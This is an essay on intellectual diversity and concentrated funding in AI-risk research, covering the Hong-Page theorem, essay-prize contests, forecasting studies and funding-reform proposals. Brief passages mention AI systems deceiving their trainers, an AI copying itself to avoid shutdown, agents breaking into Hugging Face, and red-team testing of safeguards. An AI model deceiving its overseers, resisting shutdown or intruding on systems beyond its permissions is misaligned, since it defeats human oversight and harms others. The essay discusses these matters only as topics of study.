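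Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sides with Thompson and adds that the condition Page quoted in his reply isn't in the book, and that the book's actual wording doesn't rule out her counterexample. The example with Ann, Ben and Cal is adapted from Romaniega's paper, where he claims that a group without the best searcher can't beat her. This is wrong by the average that the theorem uses, because Ben and Cal together reach 75 from the three lower starting points and average 81.25, which is better than Ann. Two weaker people can therefore sometimes beat the best one without her help, but the example was designed to produce this result and doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere.

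The simulation is better evidence, but Thompson thought it showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the typical random team. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, rejected this criticism because other diverse teams regularly beat random ones. They also reproduced the original result. Nine random searchers beat the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes (sets of values to search).

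However, Grim and colleagues found that the best searchers were not experts. On one landscape, all of the top nine used steps of 4 and 12, while on the next two none of the top nine used either. Because the values were random, success on one problem did not predict success on another, and the top searchers were just lucky. Grim and colleagues then smoothed the landscapes, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Searchers who did well on one smoothed landscape tended to do well on others like it, and teams of these experts usually beat more diverse teams. Reijula and Kuorikoski also replicated the original models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not a reliable guide to when.

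Cremer and Kemp leave out these conditions. They write that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one even if its members are individually less accurate, and that diversity brings larger gains than individual accuracy. But the theorem is about finding solutions, not making accurate estimates, and a group that is good at one may be poor at the other.

Hong and Page also assume that everyone ranks the solutions in the same order. If Ben thinks the solution worth 75 is better than the one worth 100, he will undo Ann's improvement and the search may never end. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover moral diversity, which is a central concern of *Democratising Risk*.

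### Landemore's step to democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore extends the theorem from teams to whole societies, and Cremer and Kemp cite her for the claim that inclusive democracies should choose better than even "the wise few". She starts from the premise that cognitive diversity matters more to a group than individual ability. She argues that because nobody can know which problems a country will face in twenty years, nobody can know whose way of thinking it will need. The easiest way to include the right people is therefore to include everyone, or a random sample if everyone is too many.

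The argument from uncertainty is appealing on its own, but the theorem supports the rest of Landemore's case less than she needs, because it assumes that no member makes a solution worse. Landemore relies on deliberation to filter out bad suggestions, and thinks one more uninformed member will at most delay the outcome. That is right if the group can recognise a better answer when somebody proposes it. In that case, if Dan joins Ann and Ben and always suggests going back to 25, they will ignore him and lose only time. But if nobody can tell which solution is worth more, Dan may persuade them, and adding more people like him will make matters worse.

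Romaniega also points out that, under the theorem's conditions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the correct answer. Landemore herself says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so at least one of the conditions must fail in real politics. Romaniega then constructs a rival theorem that allows for deadlock, in which a group with slightly less ability and full diversity does worse than a group with full ability and much less diversity. He doesn't claim that this result describes society either, only that its assumptions are no less plausible than Hong and Page's and lead to the opposite conclusion.

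Romaniega adds that if ability matters too, the same reasoning could support rule by the competent, which Landemore opposes. She argues against such proposals that any group chosen today will eventually face a problem for which it needs the people it left out. This is a reason for caution about any fixed test of competence. It is a weaker reason to include everyone in a research field, because a field can recruit new people when a new problem appears, if someone notices the problem and will pay for them.

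### Averaging guesses

Landemore also draws on a second result, about estimates. For any set of guesses about a number, the squared error of their average equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how widely they are spread. In symbols, if T is the truth, gᵢ are the n guesses and m is their mean,

(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ(gᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ(gᵢ − m)².

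If the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 10 and 22, the guesses are off by 6, 0 and 12. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. The mean guess is 12, and the squared distances from it are 64, 4 and 100, which average 56. The crowd's squared error is therefore 60 minus 56, or 4, which matches the mean guess being off by 2.

This holds for any numbers, and people sometimes read it as proof that disagreement makes a crowd wiser. According to Romaniega, Landemore writes that one more unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error as much as one more unit of average ability. That is true only if the other term stays the same, and adding or changing a guess usually changes both terms. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins.

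| Guesses | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 22 | 12 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| 4, 10, 22, 2 | 9.5 | 61 | 60.75 | 0.25 |
| 4, 10, 22, 40 | 19 | 270 | 189 | 81 |

Both newcomers are further from the truth than the typical member, and both increase the variance. The guess of 2 improves the crowd's estimate because it adds 4.75 to the variance and only 1 to the average error. The guess of 40 more than triples the variance, but it adds even more to the average error and makes the crowd's estimate much worse. More diversity improves the crowd's estimate only when it increases the variance by more than the average error.

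The direction of people's errors also matters. If the person who guessed 22 had guessed −2 instead, the average squared error would still be 60, but the variance would drop to 24 and the crowd's squared error would rise to 36. With 4, 10 and −2, nobody guesses too high, so nothing cancels the low guesses. A field whose members all learned from the same few books may have this problem. Recruiting sceptics would help if the members all overestimate the danger from AI, but would make the average worse if they all underestimate it.

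### Keeping a losing idea alive

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different benefit, that of researchers not giving up on an idea too soon. In his model, as in Holman and Bruner's later one, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

When every scientist hears from every other, an unlucky run of results can persuade the whole community to drop the better treatment, and nobody then collects the data that would reveal the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, misleading results spread slowly, and some people continue to use the better treatment long enough for its advantage to show. Less connected communities therefore take longer to settle but settle on the right answer more often. Zollman calls this transient diversity because the disagreement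 is useful only if it eventually ends. He illustrates the danger of settling too early with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until two Australians revived it in the 1980s.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears only when the problem is hard, which in the model means few scientists, small samples and treatments that are nearly equal. Otherwise, a well-connected community is about as reliable and reaches a conclusion faster. For example, if an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%, a trial of 100 patients will make the new one look worse about 38% of the time. If the new one cures 60%, that happens less than 2% of the time, so there are few misleading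 results to guard against.

A dominant funder could do the same damage as too much communication. If it reads a discouraging result and stops funding that approach everywhere, the work ends even if the researchers never speak to each other. With several funders who judge independently, it is more likely that at least one keeps funding the approach. This argument extends Zollman's model, which contains no funders, but none of the other models is closer to the complaint about concentrated funding.

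### Do any of the models fit existential risk?

Existential risk research looks like one of Zollman's hard cases, since the community is small and the evidence is weak. But the scientists in his model learn something from every round of trials. Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction, so a minority that held on to a correct view might never get the data to prove it, in which case the disagreement would not be transient.

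The prediction identity also holds for estimates of extinction risk, but nobody can use it to show that diversity has helped. Researchers can measure the variance of their estimates, but the other two terms are errors, which they can't calculate without knowing the truth. Funders also can't identify the most accurate forecasters of extinction, because none of them has a track record. Grim and colleagues' finding that experts do better on smooth landscapes is therefore little help to someone defending the field as it is.

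The models fit better where researchers can check an answer, such as when they test a safeguard meant to stop an AI system from helping with an attack. Finding a way around the safeguard may be difficult, but once somebody finds one, everyone can see that it works. This is close to what Hong and Page assume, and a tester who gets stuck in different places from the others is valuable even if she performs worse on average. The same may be true of finding gaps in an argument or ways a disaster could spread, but it is much less true of estimating how likely the disaster is.

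For questions with little feedback, hedging is a simpler and better argument for diversity. In *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, Futerman and colleagues (2023) point out that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any single approach, so the field should hedge its bets. Eighteen researchers signed the statement after a workshop run by FHI and CSER. The benefit of hedging differs from the benefit in the theorem, which Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes to how people's tools combine, not to spreading bets.

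Suppose ten teams are working to prevent some catastrophe, and their funder thinks there is a 60% chance that approach A rests on the right assumptions and a 40% chance that approach B does. Each team on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of success, and the others have none. Putting all ten teams on A gives a 54% chance that at least one succeeds. Putting six on A and four on B raises that chance to 68%, because the last four teams on A would add less than the first four on B.

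By the same arithmetic, a funder that gives A a 95% chance of being right should have all ten teams work on it. Assigning even one team to B as a hedge makes sense only when B's chance of being right exceeds about 12%. A confident funder can therefore reasonably concentrate its grants, given what it believes. But if it got the 95% by asking researchers it had chosen for their agreement, it has much less reason to be so sure.

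### Views that deserve exclusion

Nobody wants every view represented in the field. A commenter on the pluralism statement objected that "differences are a strength", taken literally, would mean recruiting more homophobes and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. He thought the signatories really wanted demographic diversity and more left-wing environmentalism. Another commenter asked the signatories to name which views they thought were underrepresented and which should remain so.

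The first commenter was right that the statement's wording is too broad. Its list of people to include covers geography, class, culture, gender, race and disability but not political opinion, although it also calls for more worldviews and values. Prejudice against gay people suggests no new hypothesis about how a pandemic might start, so the research loses nothing by excluding it. Conservative ideas about AI policy might lead to different laws, but Good Ventures for a time refused to fund many of the think tanks that would have worked on them. One test would exclude a view if it would not change any prediction or policy, or if it has already failed against evidence that its supporters accept. This test would exclude astrology, but not the belief that AI poses no existential risk or the belief that humanity should never build a superintelligent machine.

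Opening a field to more views may also fail to give them equal room. One commenter who knew CSER's internal discussions wrote that CSER was meant to be pluralistic, but that its most activist group had become its public face and crowded out quieter dissenters. Futerman replied that spreading the power to fund research beyond a few funders would help, but admitted that it would not solve the problem. Having more funders would protect quiet dissenters from losing their salaries, but they could still be ignored.

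The drawbacks of too much variety are harder to dismiss. Futerman and colleagues concede that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. They think pluralism is still worth it, partly because early agreement would be unwise when so little is known. But researchers need to use one another's results. If one group counts a billion years of stagnation as a catastrophe and another counts only extinction, averaging their estimates is meaningless because they are estimating different things.

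Futerman and colleagues also want people with different views to work closely together, but in Zollman's hard cases a minority view survives because its supporters have little contact with other researchers. Groups can reconcile the two by developing their ideas separately and comparing them later, though no one knows how long they should wait.

In their conclusion, Cremer and Kemp call on the field to converge on a trustworthy methodology and also encourage researchers to find entirely new approaches. These aims are compatible if researchers agree on definitions and on publishing their data and assumptions, but remain free to disagree about which risks are largest and what to do about them.

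## Prizes and joint studies that paid for disagreement

A funder can't sensibly plan for being wrong if everyone it consults shares its assumptions. In 2022 and 2023, two of the field's largest funders, the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, paid people to challenge their assumptions by sponsoring three essay contests. Open Philanthropy also funded a study in which people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks trying to work out why.

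### Three contests

Two of the contests were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work as well and as cheaply as people.

| | EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | AI Worldview Prize | AI Worldviews Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | FTX Future Fund | FTX Future Fund | Open Philanthropy |
| Year | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Question | What is wrong with the ideas or work of effective altruism? | When will AGI arrive, and how likely is it to cause an existential catastrophe? | The same, with slightly different dates |
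| Judges | 14 people, many from the movement's own organisations | The fund, with outside forecasters as a check | Anonymous Open Philanthropy staff |
| Prize money | $120,000 | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize, probably never paid | $225,000 |
| Entries | 341 | Not known | 135 |
| Winning entries | 31 | None | 6 |
| Stated change in grants | GiveWell expected to lower one estimate | None | None |

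In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Teperowski Monrad (2022) invited "red teaming", which means looking for the strongest case against a plan, whatever one thinks of it. They worried that people in the movement would come to defer to one another too much, and they quoted MacAskill's remark that it would be "very bad indeed" if people had to hold certain beliefs to get funding. They told entrants that the judges would ask how far an essay had changed their minds about something important. Prizes ran from $1,000 to $20,000, and nobody won the $100,000 offered for work likely to change the movement's course.

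The contest had at least one practical effect. Michael Plant and two colleagues argued that GiveWell's estimate of the value of deworming children gave too little weight to how the benefits fade over time. GiveWell agreed that correcting for this would lower the estimate and said an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. No funder seems to have announced a comparable change in its grants for AI.

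The AI Worldview Prize was far more ambitious. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) published the fund's own probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of them past a set threshold. One was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if somebody developed it by 2070. An entrant could win by moving this down to 7% or up to 35%. By Bayes' rule, lowering it to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one. Raising it to 35% takes evidence about three times as likely if there will be a catastrophe as if there won't.

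FTX went bankrupt seven weeks later, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. He suggested that entrants save their work for Open Philanthropy, which was planning its own contest.

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered much smaller prizes, from $25,000 to $50,000. Two-thirds of an entry's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts involved. In 2024, a forum user asked in *Prizes for EA red teaming* whether the earlier red-teaming prizes would return. Nothing on the same scale seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

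### Which criticism won

Critics can accept a funder's aims but dispute a step in its reasoning, such as a number in a spreadsheet. They can also dispute the aims, or object to the funder's power whatever its aims. In their paper, Cremer and Kemp mainly dispute funders' aims, while Cremer also objects to funders' power in a separate post.

Most of the money in the red-teaming contest went to people who disputed a step in an existing analysis. Alex Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider to the movement, won $25,000 for two essays on how GiveWell and others handle uncertainty. To write them, he rebuilt GiveWell's entire cost-effectiveness model. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when AGI would arrive, partly from the amount of computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. Lin questioned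 whether the AI designs of 2022 could be scaled up to AGI. She also pointed out that nobody knew how to define a set of designs that was small enough to search but sure to include one that would work.

Criticism of moral aims also won prizes. Lukas Gloor received $20,000 for an ethical framework in which everyone must meet a minimum standard of decency but may largely decide for themselves what to do beyond it. Someone who accepts this framework has no overwhelming duty to secure an enormous future, a duty that Cremer and Kemp consider central to the techno-utopian approach. Six winning entries, including Gloor's, mainly disputed moral aims or the reasoning used to justify them, and together they won $33,000, or 28% of the total. Other readers might classify some of the smaller winners differently, but most of those received only $1,000 each.

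Criticism of power did worse. The closest winner was a list of ways money can make things worse, by Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The list won $1,000, and the judges complained that it relied on stylised examples. They also rewarded attacks on powerful organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was helping to run the contest, and Open Philanthropy, whose chief of staff was on the panel. (Judges with a conflict of interest stood aside.) But those essays argued that the organisations had done their work badly, and none mainly argued for taking power away from a funder.

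One pseudonymous entry, *The Effective Altruism Movement Is Not Above Conflicts of Interest*, warned about the movement's reliance on Bankman-Fried, whose fortune funded the prizes. It won nothing, and FTX collapsed about ten weeks after the contest closed. The essay looks more prescient in hindsight than it was, since a warning about conflicts of interest isn't evidence of fraud, and 309 other entries also won nothing. Still, the rules did not favour it, because Vaintrob and colleagues had cautioned entrants against criticising a specific individual's actions or motives. This is a sensible precaution against spite, but when much of a field's money comes from one man, criticism of its funding will be partly about him.

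The judges may simply have thought the more radical entries were worse. One judge, who read 170 entries, found that almost all the academic papers attacked an outdated version of effective altruism, from before its turn to longtermism. The panel also tried to prevent timid choices by giving no judge a veto and allowing a divisive essay to win if a few judges strongly supported it.

But the criteria favoured proposals for modest changes. The organisers said they would be most interested in essays that recommended a specific, realistic change, and one panellist suspected that the more deeply an entry criticised the movement's foundations, the less clear its recommendations were. The judge who read 170 entries also thought that a fundamental challenge rarely persuades people on first reading, but changes their thinking over about three years. If he is right, judges who have to say within a month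 whether an essay changed their minds will undervalue such challenges.

At least four of the six winning entries in Open Philanthropy's own contest argued that the sponsor was too worried, because AGI was further away or less dangerous than many people in the field believed. Those four won $162,500 of the $225,000 in prizes. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for an argument from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everybody rich or kill everybody within thirty years, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would be high. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither outcome.

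Quintin Pope won the other $50,000 prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI system's abilities to suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. Among the smaller winners, David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would learn to deceive its trainers by default, and Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Bates won again, receiving $25,000 for an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges had sometimes rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected.

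### Does general criticism cost anything?

While the red-teaming contest was still open, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* that organisations welcome sweeping criticism because they lose nothing by it. He gave the example of his own profession, describing the many seminars on racism and bias in psychiatry at the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting. He wrote that psychiatrists happily agree that their field is systemically racist, but get annoyed if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine, a newer and patented drug, instead of ordinary ketamine.

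The charge of racism implies nothing about what any particular psychiatrist did wrong, and the only response it calls for is more awareness. The question about ketamine suggests that the psychiatrist being asked is failing patients whom other doctors treat better, and that she should learn about an unfamiliar drug.

Alexander thought the same was true of effective altruism. He compared an essay that accused the movement of excessive individualism with Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. He could have guessed the essay's conclusion before reading it, nobody in particular lost status because of it, and it was hard to say what anyone should do in response. Sempere's review, which later won $5,000, concluded that the programme had done less good than the foundation's global health grants. Specific people could resent and dispute that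 conclusion, and readers argued with Sempere about his arithmetic and his fairness.

Alexander thought a movement should sometimes change its basic outlook, but that such changes begin with small, persistent errors. Astronomers had reason to doubt Newton's theory of gravity because it got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. A hundred reviews like Sempere's might likewise reveal a deeper fault in how effective altruists make decisions.

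According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he wrote the essay because he knew somebody would argue the opposite, that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off challenges to their whole outlook. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz soon made a similar argument. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but asked readers to notice which kinds the announcement had said not to expect a reward for. The judges gave him $1,000, though many disagreed with him.

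The results fit Mowshowitz's view a little better, since most of the money went to specific criticism. But they would look much the same if specific criticism had simply been better. GiveWell's response doesn't fit either view neatly, because GiveWell accepted a specific criticism that could cost some of its grantees money and started its own contest to attract more criticism.

Neither view deals well with demands that are both radical and specific. Alexander complains that sweeping criticism doesn't specify who would lose by it or what should be done. Cremer's call to break up the big funding bodies specifies what should be done, and it is clear that Moskovitz and Tuna would lose control of much of their money. They would lose far more than Open Philanthropy lost from Sempere's review, which criticised a programme the organisation had already ended. Alexander's argument therefore gives funders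 a reason to be suspicious of criticism they enjoy, but no reason to dismiss criticism of their power as empty.

### Whose question and whose judges

A funder that sets the question can exclude the criticism it would find hardest to accept, even by accident. One reader of Beckstead's announcement noticed that someone who persuaded the Future Fund that AI was dangerous, but that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, could not win any of the prizes. The fund replied that it had wanted to start with something it could judge relatively cleanly. There was also no prize for changing the estimated cost of making AI safe, though the same reader pointed out that a tenfold change in that estimate would matter as much to a grantmaker as a tenfold change in the risk, and would probably be easier to argue for.

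Open Philanthropy's questions had a similar limit. They allowed some unusual views, and Schukraft told one reader that an essay about humanity losing control to a whole population of AI systems would be acceptable. But *Democratising Risk* would not have answered either question, and neither would an essay arguing that campaigns for a moratorium deserved the money then going to technical research.

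Beckstead, of the Future Fund, conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have an outside company appoint a second jury of forecasters to look for entries that deserved a prize but had not received one.

Open Philanthropy used only its own staff as judges. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose essay on existential risk had won $1,000 in the red-teaming contest, objected in the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the rest of the panel with leading researchers, because groups of like-minded people tend to reinforce one another's views. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink and also feared that the judges might miss an excellent point if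 its author wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which he thought an outsider would find harder to represent. Several readers agreed that it would be pointless to reward arguments the foundation did not find convincing, but Thorstad answered that it should be looking for arguments that *were* convincing.

Schukraft's defence would be sufficient if Open Philanthropy were one of twenty funders, but it is weaker because Open Philanthropy dominates its field. But Open Philanthropy gave most of the prize money to people who thought it was exaggerating the danger, which it did not need to do just to look open-minded. The contest is good evidence that the foundation was willing to hear that it was wrong about AI. Open Philanthropy did not ask whether it had too much power, so the contest is no evidence about whether it would listen to that criticism.

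The contests were also cheap. Even with an additional $75,000 prize, Open Philanthropy spent $300,000, about 0.15% of what it had granted for risks from AI by December 2021. Its $225,000 for essays averaged about $1,700 per entry, and most entrants received nothing. Contests on these terms attract people who can already afford to write without pay. Schukraft and Favaloro warned that judges would find it harder to engage with entries longer than 5,000 words. A critic who needed three years and two assistants to develop an alternative would have had to apply for an ordinary grant.

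A funder could make such a contest more convincing by stating in advance what it would do if the entries changed its judges' minds. For example, it could promise to cut its AI grants by a third if the judges' median estimate of the danger fell by half. The Future Fund came closest by publishing its probabilities and saying that different ones would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, but it didn't specify what the changes would be.

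### Forecasters against worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people who disagreed to persuade one another. In a tournament from June to October 2022, it brought together 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander wrote that the two groups were supposed to converge but mostly did not. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too many other questions to consider in the time available.

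Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. The additional $75,000 prize went to the institute for its report on the tournament. Schukraft called the report the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI.

Before Alexander wrote, the institute had run a smaller study that tested his explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 AI sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking by video. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. The percentages and years in the table are medians.

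| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours worked (median) | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

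The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics had little to do with this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

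Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also thought that AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in long chains of theoretical reasoning.

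The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm, including a collapse in human well-being, within a thousand years. The study defined an existential catastrophe as only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups therefore disagreed partly about when things would go wrong and how badly.

Rosenberg and colleagues also had the participants look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Given how likely each side thought a yes was, the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 points to 21.5. The institute noted in its summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, that if a single question were likely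 to settle the matter, the two sides would already disagree less.

These estimates are now dated. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory would, and they made their forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The joint study's twenty-two participants are also too few to represent either camp. The institute has begun to check the tournament's short-range forecasts against events, to find out whether short-run accuracy goes with any particular view of the long run (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

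The study is some evidence against the suspicion that a funder always gets the result it wants. Open Philanthropy paid for a report in which skilled forecasters put the danger at less than a hundredth of the figure given by experts whom its own staff had helped to choose. The report also shows a limit of the essay contest, because no judge on Open Philanthropy's panel started anywhere near the sceptics' view. The least worried judge put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, assuming that somebody developed AGI by 2070. This is about forty times the sceptics' final estimate, although the two questions differed slightly.

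Weeks of discussion barely moved either group, so a judge who remains unconvinced by an essay is not necessarily acting in bad faith. But the same result suggests that a funder will seldom change its mind by buying essays. For both groups, one of the most informative signs was whether their own peers changed their minds about AI. Grantmakers whose peers all hold the same view will rarely see this happen, so the people a foundation hires and consults may affect its beliefs more than any essay it pays for.

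## Proposals to spread control over funding and research

Cremer wanted people other than funders to help decide what to fund, whereas a prize only lets critics argue with a funder. After several funders said on the forum that they would pay for critical work, she drafted *EA Structural Reforms* with comments from Kemp and circulated it among funders. List A contained ideas she was fairly sure about, and she wanted somebody to work full time on implementing them. List B contained ideas she thought should be researched first. *Doing EA Better*, written by an anonymous group, adopted many of her proposals in January 2023 and added others, some with deadlines.

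The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the mildest to the most radical.

| Proposal | Who would decide on grants | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and disclosure | The present funders, under closer scrutiny | Researchers depend on funders |
| More funders | New donors and their advisers | A few funders supply most of the money |
| Regranting | Individuals with their own budgets | Funders share one framework |
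| Panels of recommenders | Several evaluators, each with part of the budget | Funders share one framework |
| Lotteries | Chance, after a check for quality | The range of views studied is narrow |
| Members' votes | People in the movement, or a random sample of them | Funders share one framework |
| Citizens' assemblies | The present funders, guided by a sample of the public | The field's conclusions lack legitimacy |
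| Breaking up large funders | Several independent foundations | A few funders supply most of the money |

### Protection and disclosure

Cremer proposed legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers in the movement's organisations, though this would not change who makes grant decisions. She also wanted every institution to list its funders on its website, and grantmakers to report their conflicts of interest in detail. According to *Doing EA Better*, disclosures in August 2019 showed that the Long-Term Future Fund had made several grants to housemates and friends of its grantmakers. The fund then appears to have stopped publishing such disclosures.

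In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer argues that rewards for whistleblowers and democratic control of grants would probably have reduced the damage from FTX. That is hard to establish, because the fraud took place inside Bankman-Fried's companies and protections for charity staff would have covered few of the people who knew about it. Cremer also concedes that disclosure is not enough, since Enron had thorough conflict-of-interest rules and its executives evaded them.

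Moskovitz suggested something similar in a forum discussion of her proposals, an appeals board that could hear complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would keep the final say but have good reason to follow the board's advice. This might reassure frightened researchers more than a funder's promise, because someone other than the funder could compare their rejected proposals with funded ones. The board's usefulness would depend largely on who appointed it and whether it could see the funder's files, which Moskovitz did not discuss.

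The mildest reforms got little attention. The forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expresses surprise at how little people discussed Cremer's list after FTX collapsed, and calls whistleblower protection obviously worth having. Another post, *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform*, complains that talk of reform lacked specifics and suggests raising a modest sum to pay for detailed plans. Cremer wrote in her draft that she would set out her reasons only if funders clearly signaled that it was worth her time. Without those reasons, funders had less to judge the ideas by, so the two sides could get stuck.

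### More funders

Cremer wanted each of the movement's institutions to halve its reliance on the movement's funders within five years. An institution would then have to convince outsiders that its work was good.

This would be very hard for some institutions. Suppose a centre gets $800,000 a year from the movement's funders and $200,000 from elsewhere. To reduce the movement's share from 80% to 40% without shrinking, it would have to triple its outside income to $600,000. If it found no new donors, it would have to cut its budget to about $333,000 to meet the target. A strict deadline could close the centres with the fewest alternatives, which may include those with the most unusual ideas.

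List B includes a "counter foundation", which would pay for investigative journalism and critical research on the movement and on philanthropy. It would have independent managers and its own donations, with guaranteed minimum funding proportional to the movement's other spending. Cremer doesn't say how high the minimum should be. At 1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, it would have been $4 million, about 18 times the $225,000 in prizes from Open Philanthropy's essay contest. That could pay for several years of research by a critic. But if the large funders had to make up any shortfall, the counter foundation would depend on the people it was investigating, unless they committed the money well in advance.

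When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it presented the new name as part of a move from serving mainly Moskovitz and Tuna to serving many donors, who can pay into funds that its staff manage. This gives grantees some protection, because if Good Ventures refuses to support a subject, the staff can look for a donor who will. But the same staff assess proposals whoever pays, so a researcher they turn down does not get a second opinion.

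Coefficient's appeal for more donors to AI safety could spread control over funding and research, but only if the new donors make their own decisions. A donor who asks Coefficient what to fund gives the same decision-makers more money to direct. Many new donors may also already share Coefficient's outlook. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, forum user jenn (2025) wrote that many people working in AI were familiar with effective altruism and planned to direct donations towards it.

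### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives several people budgets and lets them make grants on their own judgement. Berger preferred this to voting. Commenting on *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a January 2023 forum post against collective control, he wrote that the better arguments for involving more people were about making good decisions. He thought those arguments favoured more regranting and forecasting tournaments, which might not look much like democracy.

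The FTX Future Fund ran the best-known regranting scheme. One commenter thought its willingness to trust many regrantors early on had led to more experimental and ambitious grants. *Doing EA Better* also praised the scheme, but noted that the fund picked the regrantors, most of whom held the movement's usual views, and still had to approve each grant. The fund could therefore block research on a topic, such as a moratorium on AI, even if many regrantors supported it.

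Manifund started its own regranting programme in 2023. Its regrantors can generally fund a project without persuading a committee that it is good, which spreads decisions further than the FTX scheme did. But the whole platform gave about $6 million in 2025, roughly 1% of the philanthropic total for AI safety in the estimates above.

Open Philanthropy also had a regranting programme. Moskovitz explained that Open Philanthropy considered its own grants the best within its areas of specialisation, but not the best possible. One grant under the programme gave $10 million to an organisation working on renewable energy in Southeast Asia. Such grants let other specialists decide how to spend the money, but they did not give AI risk researchers anywhere new to apply for funding.

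Some schemes give a regrantor more money if their earlier grants turn out well. This rewards skill where people can see the results. But nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the risk of extinction, so somebody has to estimate it. If the estimators share the funder's assumptions, a regrantor who rejects those assumptions may get less money to grant as a result.

### A panel that doesn't have to agree

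Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel but does not ask it to reach a consensus. In outline, its procedure works as follows:

1. The fund invites applications and chooses several people, called recommenders, to assess them.
2. Each recommender states how valuable a grant to each applicant would be. The value of an extra dollar usually falls as the applicant receives more.
3. The funder decides how much weight to give each recommender, which works like giving each of them part of the budget.
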